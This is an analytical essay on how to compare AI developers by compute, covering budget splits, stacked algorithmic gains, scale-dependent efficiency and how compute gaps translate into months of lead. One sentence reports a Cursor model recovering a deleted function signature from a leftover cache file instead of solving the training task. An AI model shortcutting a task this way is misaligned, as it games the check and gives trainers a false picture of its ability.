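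Company accounts are more informative about Erdil's question. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60% to 40%. Erdil's rule gives exactly this split with Ord's weight, though the match is probably luck. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. The two kinds of spending were still within a factor of ten of each other, as Erdil expected.

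However, R&D compute includes much more than training released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If OpenAI's share applied to Anthropic, its final runs in 2025 would have cost about $0.4 billion, a seventh of its inference bill. So inference spending is roughly equal to spending on research as a whole, but Erdil's model doesn't account for experiments separately.

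Company budgets are also an unreliable guide to the compute used to train individual models. GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, even though OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Where the budget misleads

The budget argument depends on developers being able to move compute to wherever it helps most, and some chips prevent this. Denain and Wu note that Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, and large pretraining runs depend heavily on those links. Suppose 8 of B's 11 units were in chips that could do RL but not pretraining. B would then have 3 units for pretraining and 8 for RL, and about half the effective compute it could get from the same budget if every chip could do both.

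Text can also run out. If two developers have budgets of 10 and 30 units and each puts a quarter into RL, the larger one leads by a factor of 4.3. But if there is only enough good text for 7.5 units of pretraining, the smaller developer is unaffected, while the larger one has to put its other 22.5 units into RL, and its lead falls to 9^(1/3), or 2.1.

A shortage of RL environments matters less with these weights. If neither developer can use more than 2.5 units of RL, the larger one puts 27.5 into pretraining and leads by 3.7. Epoch AI lists both shortages as reasons training compute might grow more slowly than it expects. Developers can make more environments, but not always good ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on 25 times more synthetic tasks than for the previous version, after the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. In one task, the model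 recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

Cursor is also a follower that needed almost none of its own compute for one stage. It started from Moonshot's published model, so it could use most of its compute for later training. If B did the same with a published base model as good as A's, it could put all 11 of its units into RL, against A's 10. The two would then be level in training, although A's budget is 3.6 times larger. A published base model may not be enough for long, since Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute.

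Followers can copy later stages too. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A follower can also skip experiments that the leader has already run. This might explain why MiniMax's final runs took a larger share of its R&D compute than OpenAI's did. Denain and Wu consider this evidence inconclusive, because Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would be about 12% without its video models.

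The argument fails most clearly when developers use different methods. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributes many recent capability gains to better algorithms and says that compute tracks progress less closely than outsiders expected, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guesses that pretraining improvements available in 2026 are worth about a factor of 3 in effective compute. A developer with those improvements could make up most of a threefold budget disadvantage against one without them, reducing the effective-compute gap from 4.3 to 1.4.

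## Why stacked algorithmic gains fall short of their product

Vladimir Nesov guessed a factor of 3 for the pretraining improvements of 2026, which covers many changes. Developers usually test changes one at a time and multiply the results, so a 2-fold gain and a 3-fold gain count as a 6-fold gain. That works if they measure each gain on top of the previous one. If they measure each gain separately, the product can be far too large. In one experiment, four changes whose separate gains multiplied to 3.55-fold together gave only a 1.33-fold gain.

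### When multipliers chain

Take three training methods. Method 1 adds an improvement to method 0, and method 2 adds another to method 1. Let $C_0$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the compute each method needs to reach the same level of performance. The first gain is then $C_0/C_1$, the second is $C_1/C_2$, and

$$\frac{C_0}{C_1}\times\frac{C_1}{C_2}=\frac{C_0}{C_2}$$

$C_1$ cancels, so the product is exactly the gain from method 0 to method 2. This holds for any number of steps, regardless of how the improvements work.

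It does require every measurement to use the same level of performance. This matters when a gain varies with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore writes the gain as a function $f(C)$, where the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. For two steps the chain becomes

$$f_{02}(C) = f_{01}(C)\times f_{12}\!\left(\frac{C}{f_{01}(C)}\right)$$

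Suppose method 0 uses 1,000 units of compute and the first improvement cuts that by a factor of 10. Method 1 then needs 100 units, so the second improvement has to be measured at 100 units. If it gives a factor of 3 at 100 units and 5 at 1,000 units, the total gain is 30. A developer who tested both improvements at 1,000 units and multiplied the results would report 50.

Separate tests need a further condition. Say a developer adds improvement X alone to method 0, then Y alone, and needs $C_X$ and $C_Y$ units to reach the target. With both, it needs $C_{XY}$. The product of the separate gains equals the joint gain only if

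$$\frac{C_X}{C_{XY}} = \frac{C_0}{C_Y}$$

Y has to reduce the compute needed by the same factor whether or not X is present. Improvements that meet this condition are orthogonal. Checking it takes four systems, as the cross-term test for pretraining and RL did.

### Removing one part at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* checked the condition for changes that developers made to the Transformer after 2017. Its component tests, described earlier, put one older part at a time back into a small modern Transformer. The gains were 1.44 for position encoding and 1.17 for the activation function. Moving normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable, gave a gain of 1.87, and a simpler normalisation formula gave 1.09.

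Those figures multiply to about 3.4, and the researchers predicted 3.55 with the learning-rate schedule included. They then trained a "Retro" Transformer with all of the older components at once, and the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one.

They made a second comparison with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer.

| Change | Product of separate gains | Measured together | Measured together, single training runs |
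|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

Nearly all of the second row's shortfall comes from the first row, so it adds little further evidence. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives 6.1, the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Multiplying that by 1.33 gives 8.1, close to the measured 7.9, as the chaining proof requires. Unlike the gains the researchers measured separately, those they measured in sequence multiply to roughly the combined gain.

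They compare the shortfall to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform far worse there than it did in the Model T, because the rest of the car was designed for a different engine. This test would therefore overestimate how much engines have improved. A training algorithm can similarly depend on the architecture it is used with. Adam makes Transformers more efficient, for example, but the best LSTMs mostly used other algorithms.

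A hypothetical two-part system shows how this produces the numbers. The table gives the efficiency of each combination of old and new parts, relative to the system with both parts old.

| | Old part Y | New part Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old part X | 1 | 0.71 |
| New part X | 0.71 | 1.33 |

Removing either new part from the modern system cuts its efficiency from 1.33 to 0.71, so each part appears to give a 1.88x gain. Multiplying the two gains gives 3.55x, but the modern system is only 1.33x as efficient as the old one. A researcher who instead added each part alone to the old system would measure 0.71 both times and conclude that both parts were harmful.

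Removal overstates the gains in this example because the two new parts are complements. If two parts are substitutes, removing one loses little performance because the other still does the job, so removal understates the gains and adding each part to the old system overstates them. A list of multipliers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which system the developer started from.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. In the last column of the table, which uses single training runs instead, the Transformer changes give 2.7, not far below the predicted 3.55.

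Suppose A has five improvements that B lacks, and A's engineers measured each separately at 1.5. The product is 7.6, which would raise A's pretraining lead from 3 to 23. If the improvements lose the same share of their OOMs as the Transformer changes did, the joint gain is 1.6 by the fitted curves or 4.9 by the single runs, which would make A's lead about 5 or 15. Neither correction is reliable for a different set of improvements, so A would do better to measure the joint gain directly, with a single comparison of its whole new recipe and its whole old one.

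### A case where gains nearly multiply

Some improvements interact much less. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0x, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7x.

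A model that added the effect of the data to the effect of the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. Better text helped old and new architectures by similar amounts. This is plausible because the choice of text barely constrains the network's internal design, whereas normalisation and position encoding are parts of one network and have to work together.

The test is looser than a direct comparison of compute. Adding benchmark scores matches multiplying compute only where scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the unexplained 12% includes noise as well as any interaction. Still, the product 12.0 × 3.7, about 44, probably estimates the combined gain much better than a similar product would for four parts of one network.

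### What stacked results in the 2023 survey can show

Davidson and colleagues warned that combined post-training enhancements might be worth much less than the product of their separate gains. They suspected diminishing returns when several enhancements help with the same task, but they had too little data to test this because few studies report both separate and combined results. Three of their cases show how hard it is to answer the question from published tables.

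The first is Minerva, which Google improved with fine-tuning and then with majority voting.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning alone | With majority voting added | Implied factor for voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

The last column is the ratio of the two columns before it. Voting cannot plausibly be worth a factor of 700 on one set of mathematics problems and 1.2 on another. The straight-line fit inflates the CEG where the baseline is nearly flat, and stacking makes this worse because the second enhancement adds its points to an estimate that is already too high. The table also has no figure for voting without fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it whether the two are orthogonal.

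InstructGPT comes closer to a proper chain of gains. Fine-tuning on human examples improved GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size did, and RL on human preferences then improved the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase did. Because these gains were measured in sequence, multiplying them to get 3,900 is reasonable in principle. But the GPT-3 models in the comparison spanned only a 130-fold range, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. A 3,900-fold gain would mean the smallest model matched a GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, 29 times larger than any that OpenAI tested. The product assumes that the 30-fold gain from fine-tuning still holds at that size.

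AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding contests, has the most detailed record of stacked gains. Its developers added six enhancements, one after another, to a model with 1 billion parameters and measured the share of problems it solved when it generated 1,000 candidate programs.

| Enhancement added | Problems solved | Change, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | |
| Masked language modelling | 6.6% | −0.1 |
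| Tempering | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Value conditioning | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Clustering | 12.2% | −0.2 |

The first five enhancements change the fine-tuning. The sixth, clustering, groups the candidates by how they behave on extra tests and submits one from each of the ten largest groups. A model with 300 million parameters and all six enhancements solved 7.5% of problems, more than the larger model without them, which took about six times as much training compute. Together, the six enhancements therefore have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 6.

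Half of the steps lowered the score, so counting only the successes overstates the total gain. The three steps that helped add up to 6.7 points, while the full stack gained 5.5. The enhanced models gained 4.7 points from the sixfold increase in compute. If score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the full stack is roughly equivalent to 8 times as much compute, and the three successes to 13 times. Order also affects how much each enhancement appears to contribute. Value conditioning gained 3.8 points after the three steps before it, and the table doesn't show what it would have gained alone.

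### Gains that grow with compute

Even two perfectly orthogonal improvements may not have fixed multipliers. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29 between two loss levels in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the researchers looked for the cause by training both kinds of model at a range of sizes. For each kind they fitted

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

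To find how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer with compute $C_T$, set the two losses equal:

$$A_T\,C_T^{-0.093} = A_L\,C_L^{-0.067} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_L \propto C_T^{\,0.093/0.067} = C_T^{\,1.39}$$

If two developers both use Transformers and one has ten times the compute of the other, the constants cancel and the ratio of their LSTM-equivalent compute is $10^{1.39}$, or about 24. In the same unit, A's threefold pretraining lead over B becomes 4.6-fold.

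The fits are consistent with the two measured advantages. A Transformer needs about 27 times more compute to get from the higher of the two loss levels to the lower. The advantage should then grow by a factor of $27^{0.39}$, or 3.6, which is close to the measured growth from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7.

This undermines the usual formula, which multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Measured against an LSTM, a Transformer's efficiency rises as the 0.39 power of its training compute, so ten times the compute also brings a 2.4-fold gain in measured efficiency. The two factors are therefore not independent, and an analyst who attributes physical compute to spending and efficiency to research is crediting research with a gain that came from added compute.

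It also means that one published idea can help a large developer more than a small one. If both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, a developer working at the higher loss level cuts its compute by a factor of 7.9, while one with 27 times more Transformer compute cuts it by a factor of 29.

A change in how developers scale models had a similar effect. OpenAI researchers recommended in 2020 that most extra compute go into larger models, but the Chinchilla work showed in 2022 that model size and training text should grow together. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, this correction gives a gain of about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22. Extending the formula to 10^25 FLOP would give about 46x, though Epoch AI calculates only 2x to 4x for the largest models of 2023. Both estimates assume that developers had been following the 2020 advice, which is unclear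 for many models.

Other gains shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of text helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Filtering hard also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times. If they are right, a commercial model would gain less than the factor of 12.0 for data, and that factor would be a poor guide to A's advantage from a better text collection.

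The evidence on RL is less clear. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that RL on reasoning probably improves with scale, partly because RL needs a minimum success rate to learn, but finds no conclusive evidence. The chess experiments, in which RL's value rose with pretraining, point the same way at a much smaller scale.

### The choice of reference method

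The choice of reference method can change the measured rate of progress as well as the measured gap. If a developer trains larger mixture-of-experts Transformers each year and changes nothing else about its method, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so there is no growth relative to them.

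The reference for a gap between two current developers should be a method that the follower could use. B already trains Transformers, so it needs 3 times its pretraining compute to match A. That an LSTM developer would need 4.6 times as much is irrelevant to B. An old reference is harmless only if the analyst uses it throughout. Multiplying A's physical lead of 3 by an efficiency gain measured against LSTMs would mix the two references and credit A with progress that B has also made.

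Stage weights also depend on the reference, because a steeper pretraining curve lowers the RL weight. If an OOM of RL on some benchmark is worth a third of an OOM of Transformer pretraining, it is worth 0.46 OOMs of LSTM pretraining, since one OOM of Transformer pretraining equals 1.39 OOMs of LSTM pretraining. The weights and the pretraining ratio must therefore use the same reference.

### How fast have algorithms improved?

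The halving time of about eight months cited earlier comes from Epoch AI, which collected the test losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Its statistical model starts from the Chinchilla law and lets the effective number of parameters and amount of text grow by a constant percentage each year. The preferred version gives 8.4 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Dario Amodei's guess of about a fourfold gain per year, which implies a halving time of 6 months, and an estimate of a threefold gain per year based on falling prices, which implies 7.5 months. The three figures agree closely.

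Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives an algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, since no comparison in its data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Multiplying the two gains, which treats them as independent, gives the 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute that Epoch AI reports. If part of the algorithmic gain existed only because compute grew, a developer whose budget stayed the same could not have obtained that part.

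Epoch AI tested whether algorithmic gains depend on scale by fitting versions of its model in which the scaling exponents change over time. These predicted held-out data about as well as its preferred version, which has constant exponents. So the data don't show whether progress came from a steady stream of improvements or from a few that become more valuable as training runs grow.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to rebuild the total gain from individual improvements. At small scale it reaches only 76×, and even that comes from multiplying separately estimated gains for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for typical compute in 2023, it reaches 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes 352× of this, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and the improvements with fixed multipliers only 2.6× combined. Measured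 in orders of magnitude, the first two make up 88% of the total.

The reconstruction relies on Transformers with only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and extrapolates across about five OOMs of compute to reach 2023. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding the fit fixed at a point inside their data, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM is also harder to judge fairly because far fewer people have studied how to tune it at scale, and better tuning would reduce the gap. On the other hand, the test used passages of only 128 tokens, and Epoch AI notes that longer passages may favour the Transformer more.

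The 24-fold figure is more robust because it depends only on the two exponents, not on an extrapolated constant. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the Transformer's exponent at 0.093, gives a ratio of about 18 to 34 for a tenfold gap.

Whitfill raised another objection to Epoch AI's method in a 2025 note on selection bias, which the same paper summarises. In historical data, the amount of compute and the quality of the algorithm tend to rise together, so a regression can attribute to one an effect of the other. Correcting for this might cut the estimated progress over nine years by about an order of magnitude, which would lower the yearly gain from about 3.0× to 2.4×. The small-scale experiments, a different kind of evidence, also lower the estimate.

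Forethought used an earlier version of the experiments, which put the Transformer's advantage at 6-fold, 28-fold and, at 2017 compute levels, 91-fold. The revised paper has 7.9, 29 and 77. From the earlier figures, Forethought reports a 21,400-fold total gain between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did, but only a 155-fold gain if compute stays fixed at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, training efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the gain comes from the single switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

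Forethought thinks the paper may understate the dependence on scale. The paper treats mixture-of-experts as a fixed gain of 2, whereas one other study estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another estimates 20 at 10^20 FLOP, with both gains rising with compute. These two studies disagree widely, which limits how far the correction can be relied on.

Forethought argues that a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back progress for longer than the 8-month figure suggests. Trying to suppress new algorithms while compute keeps growing would work less well, because at large scale even a clumsy version of a scale-dependent method would visibly beat the old one. A follower such as B would likewise improve more slowly than the industry's record implies if its budget were frozen. Forethought does not predict the future rate of progress from this, since a larger scale might also open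 up better algorithms than any found so far.

### Can a loss curve separate compute from algorithms?

The sharpest recent change in pretraining appears in loss data that OpenAI published in November 2026. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code and fitted two straight lines, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

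The horizontal axis is the release date of each model, so the plot can't separate compute from algorithms. Over a short range, the yearly fall in loss is approximately

$$s\,(g_{\text{compute}} + g_{\text{algorithms}})$$

where $s$ is the fall in loss per OOM of effective compute and each $g$ is a growth rate in OOMs a year. If $s$ were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the rate of effective growth would have risen from 0.22 to 1.56 OOMs a year. Buying chips faster could account for all of the increase, and so could better methods. A method with a steeper curve would also raise $s$ itself, in which case neither growth rate need have risen sevenfold. Separating these would take the training compute of each model and some runs of the old recipe at the new scale.

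gw (2026), an outside commentator, argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of the break. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as bringing together two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used chips it already had for a series of larger runs. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know it is true. If it is right, the recent slope is partly a one-time catch-up to which both compute and algorithms contributed.

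Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency, more than the absolute amount of compute, are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. This opinion is informed, but it doesn't include a breakdown of the OpenAI models. Kaplan published a similar loss curve for Anthropic in December, also plotted against time.

The split matters less for measuring the gap between two developers than for a forecast. Pachocki proposes comparing developers by loss, and loss on shared text would reflect the whole pretraining recipe, including every interaction between its parts. A reference method's curve of loss against compute could then convert two developers' losses into a ratio of effective pretraining compute, without multiplying separate gains. OpenAI's sample of its own code can't serve as that shared text unless other developers can run their models on it.

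The conversion would also need precise measurements. With the Transformer exponent of 0.093, a threefold lead in effective compute reduces the difference between the loss and its floor by only about 10%. A 1% error in that difference changes the estimated compute ratio by about 11%. Published estimates of the floor for web text also vary, from about 1.7 to 2.0.

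## One comparison worked from stage ratios to months of lead

Outsiders can rarely measure two developers' losses on the same text, so they usually have to compare the developers using estimates of the compute used in each stage. In the illustrative calculation below, a hypothetical developer A uses 3 times as much pretraining compute as a hypothetical developer B, 10 times as much RL compute and 5 times as much inference compute per query.

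### From three ratios to one gap

1. Fix the reference method and the task. The reference is B's present recipe, because B has to catch up. The task is competition mathematics, because Ord's stage weights come from AIME. The gap is then the factor by which B would have to multiply its pretraining compute, with its RL and inference unchanged, to match A's score.
2. Convert each ratio to OOMs of pretraining. Pretraining gives 0.48. RL gives 1.00 × 1/3 = 0.33, and inference gives 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.47. The sum is 1.28 OOMs, a factor of 19.
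3. Remove overlaps. If the RL weight already includes the benefit of longer answers, the gap is smaller, and in the extreme case it falls to 8.8. A and B have equally good algorithms, so no efficiency multiplier enters. If they differed, one comparison of the two whole recipes would be safer than a list of separate gains.
4. Test for a bottleneck. With Ord's weights in the CES formula, A's lead with all stages scaled together is 4.8 if the stages add, 4.3 if they multiply and 4.0 at a $\rho$ of −1. These are close enough that multiplying is safe here. A strict bottleneck would give 3.
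5. Report a range, together with the assumption behind each end of it.

| Assumption | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest ratio sets the limit | smallest of 3, 10 and 5 | 3 |
| B matches A's inference compute per query | 3 × 10^(1/3) | 6.5 |
| All three leads count, with Ord's weights | 3 × 10^(1/3) × 5^(2/3) | 19 |
| All three leads count in full | 3 × 10 × 5 | 150 |

The bottleneck figure of 3 is in a different unit from the others because it measures all stages scaled together. But 3 is also the gap in pretraining units on a task where RL and longer reasoning don't help, and the time calculation uses it that way.

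The figure of 6.5 suits a contest over one important problem, if B has spare chips and its model can make use of longer reasoning. The figure of 19 suits everyday use, where A's customers get five times as much inference compute per query. The evidence does not support the figure of 150.

### From a gap to months

Suppose B's effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year. After $t$ years it has grown by $g^t$, and B reaches A's present level when $g^t$ equals the gap $G$. Solving for $t$ and converting to months gives

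$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\log G}{\log g}$$

| Gap | $g$ = 3 | $g$ = 16 | $g$ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 6.5 | 20 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| 19 | 32 | 13 | 8.6 |
| 150 | 55 | 22 | 15 |

The answers run from about 3 months to about 55, but both extremes combine a gap and a rate that measure different things. The 3-fold rate includes only improvements in pretraining, so it belongs with the pretraining ratio of 3 and gives 12 months. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates include anything that raises benchmark scores, including RL and longer reasoning. They belong with the weighted gap of 19 and give 9 to 13 months. The 55-month answer comes from applying a pretraining-only rate to a gap that includes RL and inference at full value.

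The weighted gap is uncertain. It is 8.8 if longer answers account for the whole RL weight, and 31 if we use the inference weight from Jones's Hex experiments. Over that range, the lag is 6 to 15 months at the two faster rates.

These rates hold B's spending fixed. If B also increased its compute 3.5-fold a year, the growth Redwood Research reported for training compute, a 16-fold rate would become 56-fold and a gap of 19 would take about 9 months to close instead of 13. If A grew equally fast, B would stay about 9 months behind.

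In the joint unit, the gap of 19 becomes 4.3 and the rate of 16 becomes 4, and the lag is still 13 months.

A constant lag in months can matter less and less for performance. MIT IDE (2026), a brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes research in which each extra dollar of compute eventually buys a smaller improvement, so the richer developer's advantage narrows. Better hardware and algorithms help developers with any budget, and the brief uses the older finding that effective compute doubles about every eight months. At that rate, which is 2.8-fold a year, a threefold gap equals a lead of just under 13 months.

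### Where the yearly rates come from

The 3-fold rate comes from a study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI of test losses from 2012 to 2023. Test loss doesn't measure gains from RL or longer reasoning, and the data end before the first reasoning models, so the rate covers only pretraining.

The faster rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper estimates catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025.

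The method takes a score, such as 40, and lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It plots the logarithm of their compute against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. Repeating this at five-point intervals gave a yearly fall of 8.6-fold at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, 16.5-fold at 40 and about 30,000-fold at 45.

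The author averaged these slopes using a subjective weight for each score level, mostly ignoring the levels with few models. The weighted average was 1.76 OOMs a year, or 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. The median slope was 1.21 OOMs, or 16-fold. The average depends heavily on the score level of 45, and recalculating it from the published slopes without that level gives about 25-fold.

As a check, the author compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B used about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, beat it with about 7.8 × 10^23. That is an 11-fold reduction, close to what the trend of 57-fold a year predicts. However, the newer model reasons before answering, and it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. With Ord's inference weight, using seven times as many tokens is equivalent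 to about 3.7 times as much pretraining. That leaves a threefold gain over the period, or about 6-fold a year. This correction is rough, but it suggests that longer reasoning accounts for a large part of the measured rate.

A commenter on the post criticized the estimate on several grounds, first arguing that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the result. Their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, the commenter said, which made later models look like huge improvements. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim but noted that the drop in the average was still significant for so few models.

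The commenter also thought the spread of results showed the method was unreliable. With only the most confident compute estimates, the slopes ranged from 1.15-fold to about 19,000-fold a year. The author agreed that this undermined any single number, but pointed out that even the lower results were mostly above 3-fold.

The commenter's remaining objections all imply that the estimate is too high. Developers increasingly train models with known benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also substitute inference compute for training compute, and the analysis doesn't count inference compute because it scores each model at its highest reasoning effort. The compute figures mostly leave out post-training, which matters little for older models but a lot for Grok 4.

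The author and the commenter ended up fairly close. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The commenter agreed that 3-fold was too low and predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year. At 20-fold a year, A's weighted lead of 19 is worth 12 months. It is worth 51 months at 2-fold and 7 months at 200-fold.

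Underestimating the rate therefore changes the lag much more than overestimating it by the same factor, because the lag is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the rate. According to Epoch AI, relaxing the statistical assumptions behind some estimates of software progress could change them by nearly a factor of ten. For a gap of 19, a 16-fold annual rate gives a lag of 13 months. A rate ten times higher shortens the lag to 7 months, while a rate ten times lower, 1.6, lengthens it to more than six years.

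A catch-up rate is the right rate for estimating when B will match A's present system, but it would overstate how fast A can advance, because only followers can train on a leader's outputs and know that the goal is achievable.

### What the observed lags imply

The formula also works in reverse. If B is a known number of months behind, the implied gap is

$$G = g^{\,\text{months}/12}$$

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide the best data on lags. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that scores models of different ages on a common scale. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American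 open model, was 177 days behind.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. More broadly, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

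| Comparison | Lag | Gap at 3-fold | Gap at 16-fold | Gap at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when Moonshot released its weights | 64 days | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December | 93 days | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Amazon Ergo, 3 December | 177 days | 1.7 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 1.7–1.9 | 4.0–5.0 | 7.7–11 |
| Chinese and American models, longest lag | 14 months | 3.6 | 25 | 119 |

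The first two rows both describe Kimi. At the 16-fold rate, its implied gap grew by about a quarter in a month, although neither Kimi nor the Claude model it matched had changed. The measured lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so a single measurement depends partly on how long after a release it was taken.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and MiniMax combined. With the same split between stages, a tenfold budget is equivalent to 10^(4/3), or about 22, times more pretraining. That predicts a lag of 13 months at the 16-fold rate and 9 months at the 60-fold rate, even with equal inference per query. The lags observed for Z.ai and Moonshot are mostly shorter than these predictions.

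Distillation from the leaders' models could explain the difference. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis, notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. He thinks distillation could make a follower several times more compute-efficient across a broad range of tasks, but probably not ten times. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its training combined distillation with other techniques, so he treats a factor of 6 as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

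If distillation were worth a factor of 4, the predicted lag would fall to 7 months at the 16-fold rate and 5 months at 60-fold, close to the GLM lag in cybersecurity. A factor of 8 would give 4 and 3 months, close to Kimi's lag. Because the distillation factor can vary freely, the calculation can fit almost any lag, so its agreement with these lags doesn't confirm the stage weights or the rate. The calculation may also count distillation twice, because the faster catch-up rates already include followers that trained on other models' outputs.

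Unreleased models cause a separate problem. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the scores earlier with private systems. Suppose A kept a model to itself for three months before selling access to it, and B released an equally good model two months after that, as soon as it was ready. The public lag would be two months, but the real lag would be five months. At the 16-fold rate, the implied gap would be 1.6-fold using the public dates and 3.2-fold using the real ones. Ho adds that leaders could withhold their best models to prevent distillation.

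Part of the lag may also be unrelated to compute. A follower that learned exactly how to copy a new system on the day it came out would still need to train its own, and Ho gives three months as an example of how long that could take. A three-month lag like Kimi's could therefore be mostly training time.

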